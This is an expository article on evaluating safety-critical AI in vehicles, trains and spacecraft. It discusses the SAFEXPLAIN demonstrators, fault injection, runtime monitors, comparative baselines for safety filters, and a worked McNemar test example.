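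Even a testable requirement can be the wrong one. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a safety system for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities. Its one requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They verified that the system's safety agent follows this rule using a model checker, a program that explores all possible behaviours, and then tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory. Their criteria for success were that they could express the requirement as a formal property, build and verify the agent, and integrate it into the robot.

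A robot can satisfy this rule and still hit something. At 0.5 m/s with a deceleration of 1 m/s², it needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, so a stop command issued exactly at 5 centimetres comes too late. Five centimetres is enough only below about 0.3 m/s. Benjumea and colleagues state that their proof covers the safety rules but not sensor processing, ROS message passing, or the safety of the system as a whole.

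SAFEXPLAIN embedded its requirements in a development process called AI-FSM, an annex to conventional functional safety management (SAFEXPLAIN, *AI-FSM*, 2024). The process starts from the V-model, in which each stage of specification and design has a matching stage of testing, and adds the phases required for AI. These include choosing the training and validation data, training the network, and running it in operation. Organisations in the field assessed the process favourably, according to CORDIS.

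By March 2024, the partners reported that they had met "roughly all" requirements and were dealing with small deviations. Readers can't easily tell from this how safe the systems were. The project's list of deliverables, CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, describes success criteria for each milestone. A project can reach its milestones, for instance by getting its software to run on the chosen computer, without measuring how often the finished vehicle would hit something.

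### Porting to the target computer

Teams usually train a network on large graphics processors and then convert it for the smaller computer on board, often by storing its numbers with fewer digits, which can change the output. With a detection threshold of 0.70, for example, the converted network would miss a person if its confidence dropped from 0.71 to 0.69. Engineers check for such changes by running the same recorded images through both versions. If the outputs match, the conversion has preserved the network's behaviour on those images, including its errors.

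They also have to time the converted software. Even if 10,000 images each take less than 80 milliseconds, the next one may take 120 if another program is using the same memory. The longest time observed is therefore only a lower limit on the longest time possible. Two of the project's listed papers deal with estimating such rare delays statistically.

The partners had moved all three case studies to the Orin by March 2024 and considered this a key achievement. It shows that the software runs on a computer of realistic size, which many research prototypes never do, but it doesn't show that the software always finishes on time.

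### Stand-ins for missing equipment

Laboratories rarely have a train available for testing, so engineers write stubs, programs that imitate the missing equipment by supplying realistic inputs and accepting the system's commands. IKERLAN used stubs in the railway case. *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (AI-on-Demand Platform, 2023) explains that they avoid the cost of buying instruments and recreating complex subsystems outside the project's scope.

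Stubs also let engineers repeat the same encounter a hundred times, or test a collision without hurting anyone. But a stub may contain the same assumptions as the system under test. If a brake stub always slows the train at 1 m/s², a simulated train travelling at 20 m/s stops in 200 metres. If wet leaves on a real track halve the deceleration, the train needs 400 metres, and the demonstration will not have revealed the problem.

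The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996. Engineers had reused software from Ariane 4 in its inertial reference system, and that software could not handle a value produced by the new rocket's different trajectory. In the closed-loop simulations before launch, they had used a simulated version of that system instead of the real unit.

To address this risk, SAFEXPLAIN planned a deliverable on the stubs in each case study and their likely effect on the application's behaviour. Every demonstration should include such an assessment, because a successful test with stubs is evidence about the real vehicle only where the stubs behave like the equipment they replace.

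### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario specifies what happens around the vehicle, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van at dusk. Engineers derive scenarios from the operational design domain and from triggering conditions, which are circumstances that can expose a weakness in a system even when no component has failed. Low sun is a triggering condition for a camera-based detector.

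*Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (exida Development, 2025), published by SAFEXPLAIN, describes how the intended function should work in particular situations in all three sectors. A public catalogue is useful because other teams can test their own systems in the same situations, and critics can look for missing ones.

No list of test scenarios can cover every case. Four kinds of weather, four levels of light, five speeds, six types of obstacle and five starting positions already make 2,400 combinations. If the obstacle can also move in three ways, there are 7,200. A demonstration therefore covers only a selection, and success is most informative when someone other than the developers chose the scenarios or the team drew them at random. If the developers tuned the system on the same scenarios, they may have fixed only those cases.

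### Injecting faults

Besides running scenarios, which test how the system responds to its surroundings, engineers inject faults to test how it responds to its own failures. They deliberately corrupt an input, a stored number or a running program and check whether the system detects the fault, because waiting for such faults to occur naturally could take years.

| Injected fault | What it imitates | How a monitor can detect it | What detection leaves open |
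|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the images | Poor light or an ageing sensor | The image differs statistically from the training images | Whether the monitor would notice a misleading reflection in a sharp image |
| Delayed or repeated frames | An overloaded computer or a loose cable | Timestamps are late or stop advancing | Whether it would notice an old frame with a new timestamp |
| Changes to the network's stored numbers | A memory error or a damaged file | A checksum fails, or a second network disagrees | Whether the undamaged network was right |
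| A stopped program | A software crash | A regular "alive" signal is missing | Whether it would notice a program that still runs but produces nonsense |

The strength of a fault matters as much as its type. Suppose a network misses 2% of pedestrians in clean images, 25% with moderate noise and 90% with heavy noise, while the monitor flags 1%, 30% and 100% of the images at the same levels. A team that injects only heavy noise will report that the monitor catches every noisy image. But with moderate noise, the monitor accepts 70% of the images even though the network misses a quarter of the pedestrians. A good test raises the noise in small steps to find the range where the network has started to fail but the monitor does not yet flag the images reliably.

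Some injected faults have no effect. For example, slightly changing one of a network's millions of stored numbers often leaves its output the same. Counting such a fault as a missed detection makes the monitor look worse than it is, while counting it as a success because the vehicle stayed safe makes the monitor look better than it is. To avoid both errors, the results should separate harmful faults from harmless ones.

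The monitor also has to avoid raising alarms when nothing is wrong. A monitor that raises an alarm for every image detects every injected fault but is useless. In the example above, the monitor flags 1% of clean images, or hundreds of false flags an hour. The decision rule might ignore isolated flags, but then it will also respond later to real faults. Detection rates are therefore hard to interpret without false-alarm rates from runs with no injected faults.

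### Logging the response and applying the criteria

For each fault, the log should contain at least four times: when the fault began, when the monitor raised the alarm, when the command to the vehicle changed, and when the vehicle reached a safe state. If the entry is only "detected", a reader can't tell whether the alarm prevented a collision or came after it.

The car in the earlier examples moves at 20 m/s and needs 33.3 metres to stop. Suppose its camera freezes on an image of an empty road just before a person comes within the detector's range. In clear air, where the range is 80 metres, the system has 2.3 seconds to detect the fault and apply the brakes. In fog, where the range is 40 metres, it has 0.33 seconds. A system that takes 0.2 seconds to raise the alarm and another 0.2 to start braking would stop the car in time in clear air, but in fog the car would still be moving at 4 m/s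 when it reached the person.

In car engineering, the fault tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the hazardous event it can cause. The system must detect the fault and respond within this interval. As the example shows, the interval depends on the situation, so a criterion such as "alarm within 0.2 seconds" needs a supporting calculation for the least favourable conditions in the operational design domain.

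If the log meets the criteria, the result supports the demonstrative argument described earlier, that the system does what its designers required in the tested cases. The team can be confident in this claim if it reports all runs, including those it repeated because something went wrong. A failure is often more useful, because the log shows which component was late.

### The car demonstrator

NavInfo Europe's car demonstrator, described in SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025), drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One node receives data from the simulator, and a perception node finds lanes and objects. A decision node uses written rules to combine the detections, trigger braking and issue collision warnings, and a controller operates the simulated car. A supervision node checks for anomalies and poor perception quality. Another node draws the detections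 and warnings on the image so developers can see what the system is doing.

Written rules are a sensible choice for braking because engineers can read them to find out why the car braked. But the rules rely on the network's detections, so they cannot make the car brake for a pedestrian the network has missed. The supervision node has to catch such errors.

In its summary, SAFEXPLAIN concludes that the components enable robust autonomous driving scenarios with transparent safety monitoring. The summary does not include the number of runs, collision rate, detection time, false alarm rate, a baseline or a description of the faults the team injected. The release also contains a separate document and 14.5 gigabytes of files, and the code is public, so other researchers can examine or run the demonstrator.

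A simulator is well suited to producing the missing numbers. CARLA provides the true position of every car and pedestrian, so a script can count missed objects and false alarms without anyone labelling images by hand. The results would show whether the supervision node catches the perception node's errors in simulation, but they may not carry over to real streets, where lenses get dirty and pedestrians wear clothes that the simulator doesn't include.

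### The train demonstrator

IKERLAN's demonstrator is for fully autonomous train operation. According to the plan the AI-on-Demand Platform published in December 2023, the software uses cameras and neural networks to detect people and obstacles on the track or blocking the doors, and estimates their positions. The demonstrator's stated purpose was to check whether a safety pattern was viable.

Detecting people on the track and detecting them at the doors are different problems. A train travelling at 20 m/s has to detect a person on the track from more than 200 metres away, when that person may occupy only a few pixels in the image. At the doors, people are close but crowd together and hide one another, and the system must detect a hand or a bag in the gap. A single detection rate for both tasks would therefore be hard to interpret.

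The demonstrator can use simulated inputs to test whether the components exchange the right data and whether the safety function responds in time. Measuring how far away a camera on a real train recognises a person at dusk would require footage from a real line. The plan contains no target for detection distance or missed obstacles, and it does not list any faults to inject.

*Alignment and complementarity between AI-FSM and ASPICE MLE* (2025), a later evaluation of the demonstrator, compares SAFEXPLAIN's development process with the machine learning part of Automotive SPICE, a model that the car industry uses to assess how suppliers develop software. The two life cycles were strongly compatible, but comparing the high-level processes was not enough to show that they align fully. The paper's abstract gives no figures for detection rates, response times or false alarms. A careful process makes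 errors less likely, but a team can follow it and still produce a detector that misses people.

Another European project tested a comparable function on a real train. *D38.4* (2026), from Europe's Rail, reports 49 driverless runs between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands from June to September 2025. The train used stereo cameras and lidar to detect signals and obstacles, and staff at a remote centre in Utrecht could take over. Forty-nine runs are far too few to estimate the rate of rare accidents, but reporting the number lets readers see how much testing took place.

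### The spacecraft demonstrator

AIKO's case study is a spacecraft that autonomously approaches another satellite. A network estimates the target's position and orientation (its pose) from camera images. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Towards safely automating space mission operations* (2023) describes these images as grayscale and fairly low resolution. The light changes, the background may be black space or the bright Earth, and the sensor adds noise. Small errors matter in the last metres. At a closing speed of 10 centimetres per second, an image one second old misplaces the target by 10 centimetres.

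The system ran on an Orin AGX and followed the project's Safety Pattern 2, which combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. This seems to be the middle degree of reliance on the AI, since BSC says the AI only partly affects the decision in the Core Demo's version of the docking case.

In a live demonstration at a BSC event, AIKO simulated a docking approach while adding sensor noise, delaying some frames and perturbing the model. AIKO's October 2025 article *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics "detected each injected anomaly" while the safety control module continuously assessed whether docking was feasible.

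This is the most specific result in the partners' summaries of the three demonstrators. It covers three different kinds of fault, and a live audience makes it harder to hide a failure. But AIKO does not say how strong the injected anomalies were or how many there were, so its description would fit three detections out of three as well as 300 out of 300. The article refers readers to a longer technical post, but does not itself report detection times, false alarms, a baseline or what the spacecraft did after each alarm.

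AIKO's engineers also knew in advance which faults would be injected. This is normal in a demonstration, and a diagnostic for late frames should detect them. A harder test would use faults chosen by another team, including some that no diagnostic specifically checked for.

### Is autonomy in space a "deployable reality"?

AIKO concludes from the project that "intelligent and explainable autonomy in space is a deployable reality". An operator who had to approve an approach to a real satellite would need answers to several questions first:

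| The operator's question | What AIKO's article reports |
|---|---|
| How often is the estimated pose too inaccurate for docking? | No figure |
| How often do the diagnostics miss a fault? | They detected every injected anomaly, but the number is missing |
| How quickly do they respond? | No figure |
| How often would they stop a healthy approach? | No figure |
| What does the spacecraft do after an alarm? | No description of the manoeuvre |
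| Can the computer withstand radiation in orbit? | No radiation test |
| Is the system safer than conventional navigation? | No comparison |

AIKO showed that a pose estimation network and its safety components can run together on an embedded computer, and that the diagnostics can detect some faults of three kinds. These results make it reasonable to invest in further tests, but they are far from enough to show that the system is ready to fly.

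Other descriptions of SAFEXPLAIN also go further than the published results. According to CORDIS, the project aimed to meet functional safety requirements while preserving high performance. BSC then said that the project's technology makes AI-based systems safe by construction "without compromising performance". To support that claim, the partners would need to measure the same system with and without the safety components and report any difference in speed, accuracy and completed tasks. Redundant networks use computing time, and supervisors sometimes reject good predictions, so some loss of performance is likely.

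HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), which announced a June 2025 webinar, has a similar mismatch between its title and its text, which describes the three cases in the Core Demo as "toy examples". The text is more accurate. Toy examples can explain an architecture well, and the full demonstrators came later, but certification requires an independent assessor to accept evidence about a specific system in a specific use. The favourable assessment that the partners reported in 2024 was of their development process.

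### What component tests miss

Integration demonstrations are still worthwhile because some failures appear only when the components run together. A team that skips this step will discover those failures in the vehicle.

Suppose the obstacle detector needs 80 milliseconds per image when it runs alone. Images arrive every 100 milliseconds, so it passes its component test. In the complete system, other programs compete for the same memory and slow it by 30%, to 104 milliseconds. If the software queues waiting images, the delay grows by 4 milliseconds with every image. After one minute, the detector is still as accurate on each image, but the images are 2.4 seconds old and the car has travelled 48 metres since they were taken.

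SAFEXPLAIN helped fund *ROSGuard* (Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025), a study of this kind of interference on the Orin. The computer has three groups of four processor cores, and the cores in each group share a cache, a small store of fast memory. A program that uses the cache heavily can delay a critical program on a neighbouring core. ROS 2 makes delays harder to predict because it does not schedule work by deadline and usually runs on Linux, which is not designed for strict timing.

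The researchers built a regulator that gives less important programs a budget of memory traffic. In a typical configuration, it measures their use every millisecond. If a program exceeds its budget, the regulator idles it until the next budget renewal, which happens every five milliseconds. The regulator acts within 200 microseconds of a measurement that shows overuse, or within 100 if it reads the counters itself. Because overuse can begin up to a millisecond before the next measurement, a program might exceed its budget for up to about 1.2 milliseconds, which is short compared with the 100 milliseconds between images.

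The protection slows the monitored programs by about 6% when they report their own traffic every millisecond. Budgets below about 10% of the available bandwidth let the critical program run almost as fast as it does alone, but slow the others considerably. In some tests with very heavy memory traffic, measuring twice as often delayed the critical program further, an effect that testing that program alone could not have revealed.

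Altonaga Puente and colleagues used benchmark programs for these measurements, not the three demonstrators. The heaviest benchmark moves about 26 gigabytes per second, seven times as much as the most demanding vision program they list, so real interference may be milder. They did compare their regulator with baselines, including programs running alone and a simpler version that stops the less important programs until the critical one has finished. They also compared it with published results for an established regulator, but warned that this comparison is rough because the hardware differs.

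Interfaces can fail even when the timing is right. A detector might report the distance from the camera, while the planning software treats it as the distance from the front bumper, two metres further forward. Both components can pass their own tests, but when they run together, a car that leaves full braking to the last possible moment starts two metres too late and hits the obstacle at almost 5 m/s. An integration test with a single stationary obstacle would expose the error.

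Demonstrations also come first because researchers need both systems running before they can compare them. A comparison with a half-working prototype would mostly measure its unfinished parts. SAFEXPLAIN's partners have done much of this preparatory work by releasing middleware, a car demonstrator and a catalogue of scenarios that others can reuse.

The same preparatory work makes the missing numbers easier to collect. Once a simulated approach or drive runs automatically, a team can repeat it without faults to count false alarms, then with faults of varying strength to record detection times. Because developers can replace the Core Demo's supervision block, they could also run the same scenarios without it to measure how many dangerous errors it prevents.

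## Comparative baselines: choosing an alternative and measuring against it

Running the same scenarios with and without a supervision block uses the unsupervised AI as the baseline. The team could instead compare the complete system with a radar-based brake, a rival architecture or a human driver. These comparisons measure different things, and the same system can perform better than one baseline and worse than another.

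| Baseline | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The AI without its safety layer | Does the layer prevent harm? | Whether a simpler layer would do as well |
| The system with one part removed | What does that part contribute? | Whether the whole system is good enough |
| A conventional system without AI | Is the AI worth having? | Which part of the new system deserves the credit |
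| Another safety architecture around the same AI | Which architecture works better? | Whether either is safe enough |
| An accepted existing system | Is the new system at least as safe as the one in use? | Whether the old system's record holds in new conditions |
| A human operator | Would automation reduce harm? | Whether the result holds for a more careful operator |

### The AI without its safety layer

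In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA driving simulator to send a car towards a parked obstacle that its AI had missed. With the AI alone, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. It had no collisions in ten runs with Perception Simplex, a safety layer that looks for obstacles using lidar and a conventional algorithm, and stops the car if the AI has missed one.

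The comparison shows what the safety layer does after the AI misses an obstacle, not how often the AI misses one. The researchers created each miss by recording the AI's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle in the way, so the unprotected car was bound to hit it in all ten runs. Ten runs is also a small sample, since zero collisions in ten runs with the safety layer is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

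Switching off the safety layer can also give an unfair baseline if the AI was trained with the layer active. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 AI controllers, some with run-time assurance and some without. They concluded that a controller trained with run-time assurance always risks becoming dependent on it. Such a controller may perform badly without the layer because it never had to learn to act cautiously. The fair baseline in this case is a second AI trained without the layer.

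### Removing one part at a time

An ablation study removes components of a system individually to find out what each contributes. *CT-SAFR* (2026) describes one for a simulated robot whose AI output passes through several layers of checks. Together, the checks reduced the share of unsafe outputs from 18.3% to 2.4%. Removing the structural checks raised it to 5.8%, removing the physical checks to 9.2%, and removing the semantic checks to 12.7%.

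Removing a fourth layer, intended for interpretability, did not change the rate of unsafe outputs. But that layer affects how quickly someone can intervene, which the rate does not measure, so an engineer who looked only at the rate might remove a useful layer.

The components' contributions also aren't additive. Semantic checks alone cut unsafe outputs by 7.1 percentage points, but removing them from the full system raised unsafe outputs by 10.3 points. A component's effect depends on the rest of the system, so an ablation result may not carry over to a different architecture.

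An ablation is easiest to interpret when it changes only one thing. *Learning When to Act* (2026) disabled both a run-time assurance override and the training penalty that went with it, and a measure of how far a simulated quadrotor strayed from its target state tripled, from 2.33 to 6.99. The override and the penalty together clearly helped, but separating their effects would require two more tests, each disabling only one of them.

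### Comparing with a different system

Comparing an AI with a conventional baseline shows whether it is worth its extra risk and effort. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to control the speed of a 23-tonne loader. They compared it on the real machine with three differently tuned PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, running each through a production cycle. PID control, the standard industrial method, calculates a correction from the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

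| Speed controller | Speed error (root mean square) | Variation in engine demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.51 m/s | 0.11 per second |
| PID tuned for smooth commands | 0.71 m/s | 0.04 per second |
| PID tuned on the machine by a standard method | 0.57 m/s | 0.26 per second |
| PID tuned in simulation for accuracy | 0.59 m/s | 0.71 per second |

Comparing the AI with three controllers is much more informative than comparing it with one. The AI would look far more accurate if the smooth PID were the only baseline, and far gentler on the transmission if the only baseline were the controller tuned in simulation. Its error is 10% lower than that of the most accurate of the three, and its engine demand varies less than half as much. These performance gains are modest but useful, and they don't show whether the AI is safer.

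Comparing two safety architectures built around the same AI shows which one makes better use of it. Bansal and colleagues compared Perception Simplex with their own newer design, Synergistic Simplex, which also uses the AI's lane detection. Synergistic Simplex brakes for an obstacle the AI overlooked in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane. In a second experiment, the overlooked obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, where it posed no direct danger.

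| Configuration | Collisions | Routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Synergistic Simplex, the newer design, avoids most of the unnecessary stops. However, the test left out its main risk because the researchers assumed that the AI always detects the lanes correctly. Their analysis shows that if the AI gets both the obstacle and the lane wrong, Synergistic Simplex can be more dangerous than Perception Simplex, because the safety layer may dismiss an obstacle directly ahead. A few runs with faulty lane detection would have shown how much less safe the design is in that case.

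The last two baselines in the first table come from outside the laboratory. A railway might compare a camera-based obstacle detector for level crossings with the radar detector it already uses. European rail law includes a formal version of this comparison, which uses a reference system. A car company might compare its crashes per million kilometres with those of human drivers on the same roads. The result would depend heavily on whether the comparison uses average or unusually careful drivers.

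### What makes a comparison fair

When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published comparisons of safe learning methods, they found that many had given the new method an advantage over the baseline. Some studies started the new method from easier positions. Some made the baseline learn to recover from situations that are unrecoverable in reality, such as a crash. In others, the researchers tuned the new method but left the baseline at its default settings. After Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

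A fair comparison starts with identical scenarios and faults, but "the same fault" can mean a fault at the same time or at the same place. If a camera fails 30 seconds into a drive, a cautious car might still be 100 metres from a junction while a faster one is already in it. The team has to choose a definition beforehand and report it, because the choice can favour one system.

Both systems also need the same tuning effort, preferably on scenarios that the final test doesn't include. When Roullier and colleagues compared three safety filters for the loader in simulation, they gave all three the same constraints and tuned them on a separate, more demanding scenario. The simplest filter got stuck in front of the first obstacle. Their own filter finished in 137 seconds with an average tracking error of 1.5 metres, compared with 177 seconds and 3.6 metres for the third. But their filter passed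 within 1.1 metres of an obstacle, while the third stayed at least 1.6 metres away. Both distances met the safety constraint, so which filter is better depends on how much the operator values extra clearance.

The hardware budget should be equal too, including the time limit for each decision. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, propose testing all monitors on the same network and the same data. If one monitor may read the network's internal values, the others must have the same access.

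Thresholds and other settings have to be fixed before the test, because they can matter as much as the architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that rejects driving commands that would make it impossible to complete a mission. The simulated car completed 52% of its missions when the monitor looked one step ahead and 73% when it looked six steps ahead. If a team tries several settings on the test cases and reports the best one, its result is partly due to luck.

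The team can also write down in advance which results would count against its design. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) do this in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* for a proposed architecture that combines many small models, each valid in limited conditions. For example, they would count it against their central idea if the small models did not give a better balance of error and cost. They have not yet tested the architecture, but having these criteria in writing will make it harder to redefine success in a later study.

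### How a weak baseline can mislead

Even a carefully run comparison can mislead if the baseline could not have done well. Tsai and Hariri compared six configurations in simulation, with 108 runs each and the same traffic and fault schedules for all six. The injected faults made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or fall too far behind to finish in time. Missions succeeded in 44% of runs without run-time assurance and in 73% with the new monitor, each with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

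A conventional Simplex switch also reached 44%, and a collision avoidance method reached 40%. Neither detected any of the mission faults, because both check only for immediate driving hazards and have no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. These results show that ordinary collision protection doesn't cover mission faults, but outperforming these two baselines is not evidence that a mission monitor is good.

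Tsai and Hariri also included a much better baseline, a monitor that checks the same mission rules but only for the present moment. It had a detection rate of 41%, but missions succeeded in only 44% of runs, apparently because it often intervened too late. This result supports the idea of looking ahead.

### Why availability belongs next to safety

When the overlooked obstacle was directly ahead, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex both had zero collisions, but neither completed any routes because the researchers ended each run once the car had stopped. Stopping was the right response, but a car that braked at the start of every drive would have scored the same. Only the second experiment, with the harmless obstacle, could show whether a system stopped unnecessarily.

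The rules for counting failures can have the same effect. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) examines which sensors a self-driving car could do without. When the car had to be able to keep driving after a sensor fault, removing sensors one at a time produced 292 additional failures to meet the requirements. The count fell to 73, with the same sensors, when the researchers allowed the car to respond to every type of sensor fault with a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. This policy may be reasonable, but a fleet that followed it would spend more time stopped at the roadside.

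A comparison should report collisions as well as completed trips, unnecessary stops and time spent stopped. For monitors, Henriksson and colleagues recommend a risk-coverage curve, which plots the network's error rate on the images the monitor accepts against the share of images it accepts (its coverage). Suppose monitor X accepts 95% of images with an error rate of 2%, and monitor Y accepts 60% with an error rate of 1%. X might still be the better monitor, because its error rate might be only 0.5% if its threshold were strict enough to reject 40% of images. The curves show both monitors at the same coverage.

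### A worked example: 200 fault cases

In an invented example, two architectures, A and B, each face the same 200 fault cases. A fails in 18 of them and B in 10, so B seems to have nearly halved the failures.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 178 | 4 | 182 |
| A fails | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

Both architectures ran the same cases, so the results are paired and the McNemar test is appropriate. It excludes the 178 cases that both handled and the 6 that both failed, since these do not favour either architecture. The remaining 16 discordant cases comprise 12 that only A failed and 4 that only B failed.

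If A and B were equally good, each discordant case would be like a fair coin toss. The question is how often 16 tosses would split as unevenly as 12 to 4. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses. The number with four or fewer heads is:

1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517

The five terms are the numbers of ways to get zero, one, two, three and four heads. A split this uneven in the other direction, in favour of A, would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles the result:

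p = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.077

Two equally good architectures would therefore produce a split at least this uneven in about one test out of 13 (p ≈ 0.08). This is weak evidence for B and misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The 12 cases that only A failed are 75% of the cases that exactly one architecture failed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 93%, which includes an even split.

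Pairing still helped. An unpaired test would have treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of 200 cases and given a p-value of about 0.12, because some of the difference could then have come from one set being harder.

With 400 cases and the same proportions, the discordant cases would split 24 to 8 and p would fall to 0.007. But a larger test would also estimate B's advantage more accurately, and that advantage might turn out to be smaller. Even if B is as much better as these numbers suggest, a new test with 200 cases would reach p < 0.05 less than half the time. A team that expects a difference of this size should plan for at least 400 cases.

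The additional cases have to be hard enough that one architecture fails where the other succeeds. Another 1,000 easy cases that both handle would leave p unchanged at 0.077. Choosing harder cases gives the test more power, but the failure rates then no longer describe ordinary operation.

The cases must also be independent. If the team made 200 cases by slightly varying 20 scenarios, a weakness in one scenario could produce ten failures at once, and the true p-value would be higher than the calculated one. Simulators also add some randomness. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the same driving systems ran twice under the same conditions, 5% to 6% of the episodes changed from collision to no collision or the reverse. At that rate, architecture A would have 10 to 12 discordant cases in 200 when compared with itself. These should split about evenly, so the McNemar test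 remains valid, but they make a real difference harder to detect. Running each case several times reduces the problem.

Finally, the test counts every failure equally, so the team still has to compare how severe the failures were.

### Three backup-based safety filters

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared three safety filters that all rely on a backup manoeuvre. Each filter supervises a nominal controller, which does the actual task and could be an AI, though here it was a conventional program. The filters differ in how they decide when the nominal controller may act:

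- Model Predictive Shielding is an ordinary switch, which only checks whether the backup manoeuvre would still work one step later.
- Gatekeeper is also a switch, but it searches for the longest time the nominal controller could continue before a safe change to the backup.
- The backup control barrier function is an optimisation filter that keeps the vehicle in states from which the backup manoeuvre would succeed.

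The first of three simulated studies used a moving point and a circular obstacle to map where each filter would intervene. In the second, a robot had to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup manoeuvre was to hide in a pocket in the side wall. In the third, a car drove along a clear lane of a five-lane highway, with another vehicle in the next lane. The car's backup manoeuvre was to move to an empty lane on the far side of that vehicle.

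| Scenario | Filter | Time under the nominal controller | Goal reached | Average computation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Model Predictive Shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms, or 1.30 ms in parallel |
| Highway | Backup control barrier function | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
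| Highway | Model Predictive Shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
| Highway | Gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms, or 2.97 ms in parallel |

In the hallway, the other two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. Gatekeeper let the obstacle pass once and then left the pocket, because it could verify that driving on for several seconds would still leave a safe way to finish.

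The comparison is fair in several ways. All three filters had the same nominal controller, backup manoeuvre and scenarios, and the study reports progress and computation time as well as interventions. Kim and colleagues also prove that, with the same settings, gatekeeper accepts the nominal controller in every state where Model Predictive Shielding would. The direction of that result was therefore certain before the simulations, which show its size.

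But the highway study only measures unnecessary intervention. The car's lane was clear, so the nominal controller would also have stayed active 100% of the time with no filter. The results table gives no collision counts, and each figure averages only five trials. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all three filters depend on an accurate model of the vehicle, so a natural next test would give them a slightly wrong one. Gatekeeper's performance may suffer more than the others' in that test, because it relies on predicting the nominal controller's behaviour over several seconds. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the study, also helped to develop gatekeeper, which is another reason to repeat the comparison on scenarios chosen by someone else.

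Gatekeeper's computation time depends on the available hardware. In the hallway, it considered switching times up to ten seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second. Checking these in parallel made it eight times faster, but this requires a computer with enough spare capacity. All the average computation times were within the filters' update intervals of 100 milliseconds in the hallway and 50 on the highway. Judging whether a filter is fast enough for a vehicle would also require the longest computation times, which are not in the table.

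### When the baseline cannot be run

A fair objection to comparative evaluation is that the right baseline is often unavailable or unethical. Testing a car on city streets without its safety layer would endanger pedestrians, and a space agency cannot repeat a docking under identical conditions. Even where both systems are legal, real driving records only one outcome for each episode, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out. If a car brakes and avoids a crash, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not braked.

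A closed site is sometimes enough to allow testing a real vehicle without its safety filter. Roullier and colleagues drove the real loader with its AI and no filter, and it strayed up to 1.9 metres from its path. But they tested the two weaker filters only in simulation and put only the best one on the machine. The simplest filter changed its commands so rapidly that it could have damaged the transmission.

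Simulation is the most complete substitute, because it can rerun the same world with one thing changed. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* uses the CARLA simulator to run each situation three times, varying only the car's action and whether a hazardous event occurs. A team can similarly run a situation with and without a safety layer, at no risk to anyone. The weakness, again, is that the simulation may not be realistic enough.

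When a simulation replays recorded real traffic, the simulated car chooses its own path while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses this method and acknowledges that the other vehicles don't react. Li and colleagues measured how much this matters by running four AI driving systems through the same 656 episodes, first with replayed traffic and then with traffic that responds. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 to 9. Almost all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, in which a recorded vehicle kept going and hit the tested car after it had slowed down or left its original path.

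This error is especially harmful when comparing safety rules, because a rule that slows the car more often will cause more of these artificial collisions. Replay can therefore make a cautious architecture look dangerous. Collisions that were the tested car's fault went from 113 to 139, a change that could be due to chance. The ranking of the four systems stayed the same, which suggests that replay can still help in choosing between them. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their responsive traffic behaves like real traffic.

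In shadow mode, the new system runs in a real vehicle and receives live sensor data, but its commands are only logged while a human or an existing system drives. This is a good way to count false interventions without endangering anyone. For example, if the log contains 40 emergency braking commands in 100,000 kilometres and the recordings show no hazard in 38 of those cases, those 38 were false interventions. The team can also check whether the new system would have reacted earlier than the driver in real near misses.

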